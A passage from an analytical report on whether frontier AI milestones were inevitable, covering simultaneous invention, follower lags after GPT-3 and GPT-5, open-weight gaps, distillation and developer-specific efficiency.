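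The telephone is the weakest case, though it looks like the most striking coincidence. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a formal notice of an unfinished invention. Lemley (2011) points out in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that Bell had not made his telephone work by then either. Potter could not decide whether Gray's work was a serious development effort or only a description of the idea. Lemley describes Gray as an independent inventor, so the doubt is more about whether either man had finished inventing the telephone than about copying.

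### Multiples by chance

Even a long list of perfect cases of simultaneous invention would not show that each discovery was bound to happen. In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching for apples on a tree that holds a thousand. Several men reach some apples and none reach others, purely by chance. The psychologist Dean Simonton later developed this kind of model.

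Let μ be the average number of independent discoverers per possible finding. If they are spread over the findings at random, the probability that a finding has exactly k discoverers follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

With μ = 1, as in Price's orchard, the shares are:

| Independent discoverers | Share of possible findings |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 18.4% |
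| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% |

About 26% of possible findings have more than one discoverer. But the historical record includes only the 63% that somebody made, and 42% of those are multiples. Multiples can therefore be common in the record even when more than a third of possible findings were never made. For a finding to have a 95% chance of being made, μ, the average number of discoverers per finding, would have to be about 3, and then 84% of recorded discoveries would be multiples.

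The record of multiples is also weak evidence of how much went undiscovered. Suppose that half of all possible findings attract 1.9 discoverers on average and the other half only 0.1, instead of all attracting an average of 1. The share found more than once rises only from 26% to 29%, but the share that nobody finds rises from 37% to 53%, with 15% missed in the popular half and 90% in the obscure half.

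This favors the economic view more than it may seem to, because AI developers compete over milestones that everyone can see are valuable, and those presumably belong in the popular half. The model also doesn't specify timing, so a finding that everyone misses in one decade can turn up in the next. That would fit the view that the outcome is unavoidable, but not the view that any capable team would reach it at about the same time.

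### How often inventors coincide

A list of simultaneous inventions cannot show how common they are, because its compilers went looking for them. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks for studies that cover a whole field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Assuming they were halfway through on average, Clancy estimates that each project has about a 2.5% risk of being beaten. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure they solve in one database, the rate was 2.9%. American patent disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of only 0.02%.

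If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2% to 3% each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54% to 67%. That calculation treats all ideas alike, but important ones attract more competition. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that ideas people already expect to be important have many other potential discoverers, while those whose importance appears only afterwards may have few.

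Potter examined about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions rather than a list of multiples. For 105 of them (55%) he found more than one plausibly independent effort, and for 72 (38%) more than one success or near-success. The rate varied little between electrical, chemical, mechanical and other kinds of invention. This is probably the best historical evidence for the economic view, because the inventions were important and were not chosen for having been invented more than once.

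The difference between 55% and 38% comes from the definition of a multiple. The higher figure includes serious attempts that failed and people who described a workable idea but never built it. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs made one, but he almost certainly couldn't have built it with the materials available. Potter excluded work that seemed purely derivative, but he often had to rely on other writers' judgement that two efforts were independent.

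In Price's model, multiples make up 38% of recorded inventions when μ is about 0.9, which means 41% of comparable inventions would have gone unmade during the period. They make up 55% when μ is about 1.4, and 24% would have gone unmade. The model is too simple for these figures to be taken literally, particularly the 24%, which counts failed attempts as discoveries. But although Potter found the rate of multiples surprisingly high, it is still well below the 84% expected in the model when an invention is nearly certain to be made.

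### Shared knowledge and isolated inventors

Lemley, a law professor, argues that nearly all important inventions, including pioneering ones, come from several people working independently at roughly the same time. He cites a history of the steamboat that covers eight inventors. He also reports that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers, although that figure describes people who get sued rather than inventions in general. He attributes simultaneous invention to inventors responding to the same demand, using the same newly cheap components and building on the same published knowledge.

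Critics object that two people who have read the same papers are less independent than they look. Lemley sees this shared knowledge as the reason simultaneous inventions occur. Both can be right because they address different questions. Shared knowledge supports the claim that a developer is replaceable, since losing one team matters less if its rivals know the same things. But it weakens the claim that the outcome was unavoidable, because one influential paper can lead every team in the same direction, and a different paper might have led them elsewhere.

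Wars offer a rough test of what happens without shared knowledge. In two cases, competent research communities that were separated from each other did not produce the same results on the same schedule. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientific journals took more than a year to reach the other side and citations to enemy research fell by 85%. Each year of the war, the titles of scientific papers from the two sides became less alike. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he found that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on that kind of problem.

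Barnett and colleagues give an example in which the societies were far more isolated. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Spanish and Aztec societies had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, a concept of zero and professional armies. These similarities are hard to explain by copying. Drago replies that the people of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although they built long paved roads and could have pushed handcarts along them. He also objects that if every missing technology can be explained as merely late, no evidence could count against the thesis. That objection is fair. The example is also a poor guide to timing, because agreement within a few thousand years is impressive for civilisations, but the economic view of AI requires agreement within months or a few years.

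The eventual arrival of a technology also doesn't determine its form. In Lemley's account, James Watt's broad patents pushed later engineers towards alternative steam engine designs, one of which made steam power practical. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of technological determinism but makes a similar point about politics, arguing that Britain's colonies were all going to become independent but that how each did so mattered enormously.

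### Two gold medals in one week

The closest parallel in recent AI to a same-day patent filing involved the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition in which the world's best school-age mathematicians write proofs for six problems. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for a version of its Gemini model. Both models worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits, solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

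The two-day gap means very little, because the organisers set the date of the exam. The Olympiad produces new problems once a year, so any two teams that reach gold standard between one summer and the next will appear to do so together. If each team had become good enough on a random day of the year, the average gap between them would have been four months, and the chance of a gap of a week or less only about 4%. The previous summer, Google DeepMind's system had fallen one point short of gold, and OpenAI had nothing comparable to show. The results therefore show only that the two companies reached the standard less than a year apart.

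They also had a lot in common. Both used large language models trained with reinforcement learning and given a long time to reason, an approach that o1 and R1 had already made familiar. Both had access to decades of published Olympiad problems and solutions. They recruited from the same small pool of researchers, some of whom had worked at both companies, and Google's silver-medal result had shown that gold was within reach. Both failed on the same problem, but very few human contestants solved it either, so the shared failure is not a sign of copying.

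As far as outsiders know, the companies did not share their models, code or training details. They used different chips, and Google used ones it had designed itself. Google said it had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems, while OpenAI stressed that its methods were general-purpose. The Olympiad's official coordinators marked Google's answers, and OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its own.

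This was a real multiple, but between two groups that had watched each other closely for years. It is good evidence that either company could have reached this milestone in the other's place, with a delay of less than a year. It is weaker evidence about capable teams in general, for the reason Merton gave: a laboratory that tried the same problems privately and did badly had no reason to announce it.

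### From enough chips to GPT-4

Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute for a model like GPT-4 became available in 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it, but they do not show their calculation. A rough version is possible. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's A100 chip, launched in 2020, can perform at most 312 trillion of the relevant operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 35% of that. At that rate, 25,000 A100s would need about 85 days. If each cost $10,000 to $15,000, the chips would have cost $250 million to $375 million in total, or roughly 4% to 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $6.7 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2021.

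The date is therefore reasonable, although it depends on how much of the world's chip supply one buyer could plausibly get. The same run would have needed around 60,000 chips of the previous generation, which would have been very expensive but physically possible. "Available" here means that somebody willing to spend the money could have bought the hardware.

The two-year gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because its length depends on which prerequisite one counts from. The Transformer design dates from 2017, five years before GPT-4's training. The corrected advice on dividing compute between model size and training text appeared in March 2022, months before that training ended. Anyone who starts with a finished invention and counts from the last prerequisite to appear will find that the invention followed quickly. In a fair test, researchers would choose the prerequisites beforehand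 and include cases where they were in place but no invention followed.

Chip supply also depends on AI progress. Nvidia designed and made more AI chips because AI developers were buying them, and earlier language models, including GPT-3, helped create that demand. Had those models come later, the compute for GPT-4 might have come later too. The gap also reflects a race that included OpenAI, so it cannot show how long the chips would have been available before another company was willing to spend that much on a single model.

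## Whether followers would have arrived without the leader

A rival can work out a method alone or learn it from the team that got there first. Either way, the know-how spreads through the field, but only a rival that could have worked it out alone could have replaced the leader. Release dates don't show which kind of rival a team was. A model released six months after the leader's may come from a project that was always six months behind, or from one that began on the day of the leader's announcement.

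In 2022 and 2023, Ben Cottier, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, studied how long other groups took to build a model comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. He also asked how long they would have taken if they had never heard of GPT-3.

### GPT-3's followers

Cottier wrote nine case studies of large language models. The first model better than GPT-3 was DeepMind's Gopher, which finished training in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's publication. It was the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, and the first model of about that quality that many outside researchers could download. Between December 2020 and May 2022, companies in the United States, China, South Korea and Israel trained comparable models without trying to copy GPT-3 exactly.

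The length of the lag depends on whether one compares training dates or publication dates. Cottier guessed that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put Gopher 14 months behind. DeepMind waited a year to publish Gopher, so the lag between publications was more than 18 months.

Followers paid much less than OpenAI had. Cottier's estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets, are:

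| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final training run cost about one-seventh as much as OpenAI's for GPT-3, mostly because Meta had faster chips and used more of their capacity. Its chips had 2.5 times the peak speed of OpenAI's at a similar rental price, and Meta reported using 47% of that peak, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Together, these two differences meant that each dollar bought about 5.6 times as much computation.

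EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers, tried to match GPT-3 and failed. It started work in December 2020 and received free chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. Its best model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022, used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and performed significantly worse. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, thought at first that the group would probably have succeeded with more chips, but he lowered his estimate to 40% to 50% after reading Cottier's doubts. Cottier concluded that compute was the largest obstacle for followers and that the engineering skill to train such large models came second. He thought the ability to invent new algorithms mattered less.

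Meta also may not have fully replicated GPT-3 in 23 months. OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on the 14 benchmarks they shared, the largest gap at which Cottier would call two models equally good. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT and BLOOM, another open model of the same size, were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. If so, the first full replication took longer than 23 months, and two teams with GPT-3's paper and enough compute had matched or nearly matched its benchmark scores without matching its usefulness.

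### How early GPT-3 was

To estimate when a model like GPT-3 would have come anyway, Cottier first asked when experts in early 2020 would have expected one. He used three methods and took a weighted average.

| Basis | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend in training compute reaches GPT-3's level | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend reaches a tenth of GPT-3's level | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
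| The impression of one researcher at an AI safety laboratory | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The trend describes an average model, but record-setting models often used about ten times as much compute, and the second method adjusts for this. Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, was roughly that far above the trend. The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months, so Cottier concluded that GPT-3 had arrived about 11 months early, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months.

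That interval is too narrow, because it excludes the central results of both trend methods, 2 months and 25 months. Cottier noted that his calculation treated the two methods' errors as unrelated even though the methods share the same data. He also thought the method that put GPT-3 only 2 months early came closest to measuring what he wanted to know. The estimate is good evidence that GPT-3 wasn't late, but weaker evidence that it was a year early.

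Cottier also estimated GPT-3's influence on other laboratories. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He relied mainly on what researchers told him. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said that the Gopher team had started scaling up soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, but that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push. The safety researcher whose impression Cottier had used in the first estimate thought other laboratories had moved in this direction about a year earlier because of GPT-3. Cottier could not tell whether the push came from inside information, the paper or the excitement after users began posting GPT-3's output on Twitter.

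Without the leader, a follower's lag would have been its observed lag plus the time the leader saved it. For Gopher that is 7 + 6 = 13 months, which puts a DeepMind model of this quality in June 2021 if GPT-3 had never existed. The first estimate gives April 2021. It is encouraging that the two are close, but both rest partly on the same researcher's remark. Cottier's interval for the time saved is 1 to 18 months, so Gopher could have arrived between January 2021 and June 2022.

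So if OpenAI had not built GPT-3 in 2020, another team would probably have built a similar model about a year later. A year is a short delay in the history of technology, but a long one in a field where training compute grows fivefold a year. The replacement was also not entirely independent, since Irving had come from OpenAI. Cottier thought that probably none of the models like GPT-3 was a case of multiple discovery.

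### Compute, ideas and willingness to spend

How much a leader matters depends on what held the other teams back. Suppose first that compute is the only limit, so that any team reaches a milestone once it can afford enough operations. Cottier's two trend dates imply that the compute used by an average large model was growing tenfold every 23 months. A company that uses ten times the usual compute would then reach the milestone 23 months early. Without that company, the others would have reached it when chips became cheap enough or their budgets large enough, and a forecaster could estimate the date from the trend.

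Suppose instead that everyone has enough compute but nobody knows what to do with it. A discovery then makes every later step that builds on it happen sooner. Without the discoverer, the field waits until somebody else has the idea, and a spending trend can't put a limit on how long that takes.

GPT-3 fits neither case well. The main idea, training a larger Transformer on more text, was public, and OpenAI had published its scaling laws in January 2020. Google could easily have paid $12 million for a training run. Cottier thinks OpenAI's advantage, especially over Google, was mainly that it was willing to spend so much on a single model. Other groups were training larger models every few months, but many researchers did not yet believe that scale mattered most.

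Meta's timetable supports this. By Cottier's estimate, the OPT project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta published four months after training ended. About 16 months of its 23-month lag therefore passed before the project began. Meta had a large research staff and plenty of money throughout, so it lagged mostly because it decided to try late.

A defender of the economic view can answer that, as costs fell, a less bold company would surely have taken the risk eventually. A training run that would have cost $12 million in 2020 cost under $2 million two years later. I find this argument persuasive for GPT-3, but it allows for a delay of up to a few years, not just a few months.

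Companies now compete to spend on known forms of scaling, so a lack of boldness is unlikely to delay the next large pretraining run. It could still delay an untested method, as it may have delayed reasoning models before o1. After OpenAI released o1-preview, the first followers needed only about four months, because the training was cheap and they already had the base models. That short lag is weak evidence of how long they would have waited without the example.

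### How far behind the followers are now

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

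These figures exaggerate how fast rivals catch up, because a company can overtake itself. GPT-5.5 Pro took the record from GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, and OpenAI made both. A fairer test is to fix a milestone and see when each developer reached it. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on its release in August 2025. In Epoch's table, which runs to June 2026, the first models from other developers to reach that score are:

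| Developer | Model | Release | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 6.0 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 9.4 |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149.7 and 148.9 in April 2026. The margins of error are several points, so small differences in score could move some of these dates by months. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 fell 0.4 points short in November 2025. Even so, six developers in two countries reached the milestone within ten months, and two more came very close.

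Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of these estimates. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured hacking skills. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* how the research firm SemiAnalysis tested AI agents on coding and other work.

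| Measure | Published | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | July 2026 | about 7 months |
| Agent tasks, Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos, Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
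| Cyber tasks, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag between open and closed models is shrinking. AISI's latest estimate is 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch's estimate of a longer lag in October is consistent with that warning, although it is based on different tests.

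Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to catch the first closed model halved with each new era. This result depends on which closed model counts as first. In the latest era, the open model Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But GPT-5.2, released soon after Opus 4.5, scored higher on the same tests, and open models took 6 months to pass it. The lag in the previous era was 8.5 months, so measuring from GPT-5.2 gives a drop of about 30% rather than 50%.

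That 8.5-month gap also depends heavily on the choice of test. It runs from o1-preview to DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, on a mixture of benchmarks. On the AIME mathematics exam alone, the original R1 had already matched o1 in January 2025.

Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because developers can train on similar tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares them with private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months could therefore be closer to eight. The private results are also biased, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may lower the models' scores.

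A short lag can also understate how long a follower needs to catch up. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind on average. It also put them 8 points behind, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover.

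### How followers learn

The GPT-3 paper listed the model's training settings, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step. Cottier estimated that publishing such settings saves a follower about 8% of the compute needed for replication (90% interval 1% to 20%), because finding good ones takes many trial runs. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings and probably saved two weeks.

OpenAI did not release its training code. Cottier guessed that the code would have saved EleutherAI two months but Meta only two weeks, because Meta had more experienced engineers. Nvidia, which profits when more people train models on its hardware, offered a partial substitute in Megatron-LM, free software for training large models on many chips. Meta, EleutherAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all used it. Followers also helped one another. Meta trained OPT partly on the Pile, a large public text collection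 that EleutherAI had assembled.

For a strong team, these savings are small compared with the six months that Cottier thought Google and DeepMind gained from knowing about GPT-3. All of these numbers are one researcher's guesses, but the ranking makes sense. A company with good engineers can rewrite missing code, but it usually has to pay for an expensive project to find out whether it will work.

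Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares followers' progress to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed soon after the first had shown it was possible. Outside language models, it gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

Researchers also spread know-how when they talk to friends at other laboratories or change employers. Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI to found Anthropic, so Anthropic's early success is weak evidence of whether outsiders could have matched OpenAI independently.

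These channels favour followers less than one might expect. Leading laboratories also read their rivals' papers and open code, and they can pay more for staff. Even a follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and it doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a gap that large.

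Distillation helps more, because copying a stronger model's answers takes far less compute than discovering good ones by trial and error. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. The benefit depends heavily on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on a set of science questions and hundreds of times or more on a set of mathematics problems.

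A small model distilled from a large one learns only part of what the large one can do. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on familiar benchmarks but worse elsewhere. A company that wants a model to reason across many kinds of tasks probably still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

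If "several times" means three to five, distillation is equivalent to roughly eight months to a year of growth in training compute, which increases fivefold each year across the industry. This conversion is crude, but the result is at least as long as most of the lags in the table above. Without the leaders' models to learn from, some followers might therefore be twice as far behind as they are now.

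### The distillation accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. It called distillation a legitimate technique that laboratories routinely apply to their own models, but objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

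MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, most of the traffic, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts*, which leaves about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. Anthropic said it had traced Moonshot's accounts through data that matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that Moonshot had later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. It said it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still going on, before the company had released the model it was training.

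OpenAI had made a similar complaint earlier that month in a memo to a US House committee. It claimed that DeepSeek's progress rests on "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Liu 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). According to Just Security, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a complaint to US senators. It alleged that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for almost 29 million exchanges with Claude from April to June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

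When Liu's article appeared, DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations, and CNN had asked the three companies Anthropic named for a response. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

Their article instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who does not speak for Alibaba. He called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that companies throughout the industry use distillation. Anthropic agrees that they do, so his reply leaves open whether Alibaba used fake accounts.

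The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, saying that Chinese progress depends partly on American models. The counts and the attribution come from Anthropic's own records.

The alleged volumes are large enough that they could have improved the models trained on them. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, or some 7,700 per exchange, whereas about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. But we can't tell from the volume how much the models improved. The allegations are also little evidence about R1 itself, because OpenAI's memo, as Liu describes it, concerned the year after R1's release.

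If the accusations are broadly right, they weaken the case that these companies would have reached the same milestones alone, but they do not show that the companies lack skill. DeepSeek published original methods that other laboratories adopted, and a company that can do the work itself may still prefer a cheaper route. The accusations also would not undermine the economic view's prediction about dates, as long as some leader keeps selling access to its models.

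### Amodei's forecast

Amodei predicted in January 2025 that the rising cost of reinforcement learning would soon mean that only the few companies with enough chips could build good reasoning models.

If "good" means good by early-2025 standards, the forecast was wrong. By mid-2026 at least seven developers had models that scored as high as GPT-5, which is well ahead of o1 and R1. Eight developers other than OpenAI reached that score or came within about a point of it. Four of those eight were Chinese and had restricted access to advanced chips.

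The forecast is more accurate if "good" means as good as the best model available. From August 2025 to June 2026, only OpenAI and Google held the top score in Epoch's table. By the end of that period, OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled ahead. Their best models scored about 161, compared with 155.1 for Google's, 154.6 for Meta's and 153.2 for the best Chinese model.

Then Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that it rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks, ten weeks after Amodei had estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Both can be true, because a model can do well on general benchmarks and still lag at hacking. In October, Epoch found that the best open-weight model on its cyber tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind,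 at the low end of Amodei's range. Cloutier and colleagues also thought K3 might outscore Fable 5 on their own mix of benchmarks, but they preferred Fable for daily work.

The narrowing that Amodei predicted had not clearly happened a year and a half later, but he gave no date, and his reasoning may still prove right. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years and could grow. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

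Distillation complicates the check, because some followers may have built their models partly from the leaders' answers, while Amodei's argument was about who could afford to build such models. Leading companies could test this by keeping their strongest models private or releasing them only to selected customers. If followers then fell further behind, their recent speed would have depended on access to the leaders' models. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, there would be a much stronger case that followers could manage without the leader.

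## Whether well-funded teams are interchangeable

A follower that has learned all it can from the leader still has to train its own model, and two companies with the same chips may get different results. The economic view holds only if those differences are small. If one company's private methods gave it the equivalent of a hundred times its rivals' compute, no rival could match it by spending the same money.

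### Measuring the "secret sauce"

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected benchmark scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer on a model's score. Release date stands for methods the whole field shares. They call the developer's effect the secret sauce, which covers anything that helps one company's models in general, such as private data, careful engineering or a stronger model to learn from.

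The benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, with scores adjusted for guessing. The fitted formula is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where y is the share of correct answers and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. On this scale, going from 80% to 90% is as large a step as going from 50% to 69%.

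Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, so a compute multiplier can express any other effect:

M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

For example, with the same compute, models from July 2024 to March 2025 scored 0.692 higher than models from the first year of the data. That gives M = 10^0.877 = 7.5, so a developer in the first year would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

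The same arithmetic applies to two real models. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first year, took about 10^23.9 FLOP to train and scored 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last period, took an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much. The exponents differ by 3.7, so compute should add 3.7 × 0.789 = 2.92.

| | Change in log-odds | Running total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | | −0.84 | 30.2% |
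| 5,000 times the compute | +2.92 | 2.08 | 88.9% |
| Better shared methods | +0.69 | 2.77 | 94.1% |
| OpenAI instead of Meta | +0.27 | 3.04 | 95.4% |
| Remainder | −1.34 | 1.70 | 84.6% |

GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, below the 88.9% predicted from compute alone and the 95% predicted when shared methods and the developer effect are added. Measured against Llama 2, its shortfall was as large as a fiftyfold cut in compute would cause. The researchers attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80% to 90% at the frontier.

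That figure explains why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023, but it does much less to explain why one company beats another in the same month, when their budgets may differ by a factor of 2 rather than 5,000. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among ten major developers. The developer's identity explained between 14% and 34%, depending on which models the researchers included. Compute, date and developer together left a third to a half of the variation unexplained.

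### How much developers differ

Mertens and colleagues compared each major developer with a group of small developers, many of them nonprofits. The ranges below are based on the published standard errors and don't include the uncertainty in the slope of 0.789.

| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Compute multiplier | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
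| xAI | 0.89 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 8.7 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 0.63 | 6.2 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 4.8 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The often-quoted factor of 61 is the gap between Nvidia and the small developers. Among the major developers, the widest gap is a factor of 27, between Nvidia and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's last place is odd given its reputation for efficiency, but the data leave out R1 and probably include several of the company's early models.

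xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much closer together. If their central estimates are right, the least efficient of the four needs about 2.2 times as much compute as the most efficient. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow by that much in about six months. However, for three of the four the range is so wide that the data cannot show whether the company uses compute better or worse than a small nonprofit. These three had only very large models in the sample. If the true slope were a little lower than 0.789, the formula would credit less of their success to compute and more to the companies themselves.

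Models from the same developer also differ in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If this variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two models picked at random from one developer would typically differ by a factor of 4, which is more than the estimated gap between the best and worst of the four companies above. Some of the variation is deliberate, because developers tune models for different purposes, and some is probably error in the data. But if even half of it is real, a well-funded company with good staff can produce a weak model.

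The largest developer advantages appear in small models. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with 10^21.4, a fiftieth of the compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute about half of this reduction to shared progress and half to the developer. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining the result on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as its teacher. Retraining alone comes to 10^21.4 FLOP, so the figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. At least part of Nvidia's advantage therefore comes from compute missing from the data, and the narrow range in the table does not rule out this kind of error.

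### How far to trust the 80% to 90%

GPT-4.5's compute is a guess, because OpenAI has not published it. Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models, including GPT-4.5, whose compute the site puts at about 200 times the outside estimate for GPT-4. With that figure, compute alone predicts a higher score than GPT-4.5 actually got. If the true figure is a tenth as large, the prediction falls to 78.5%, which is below the actual score.

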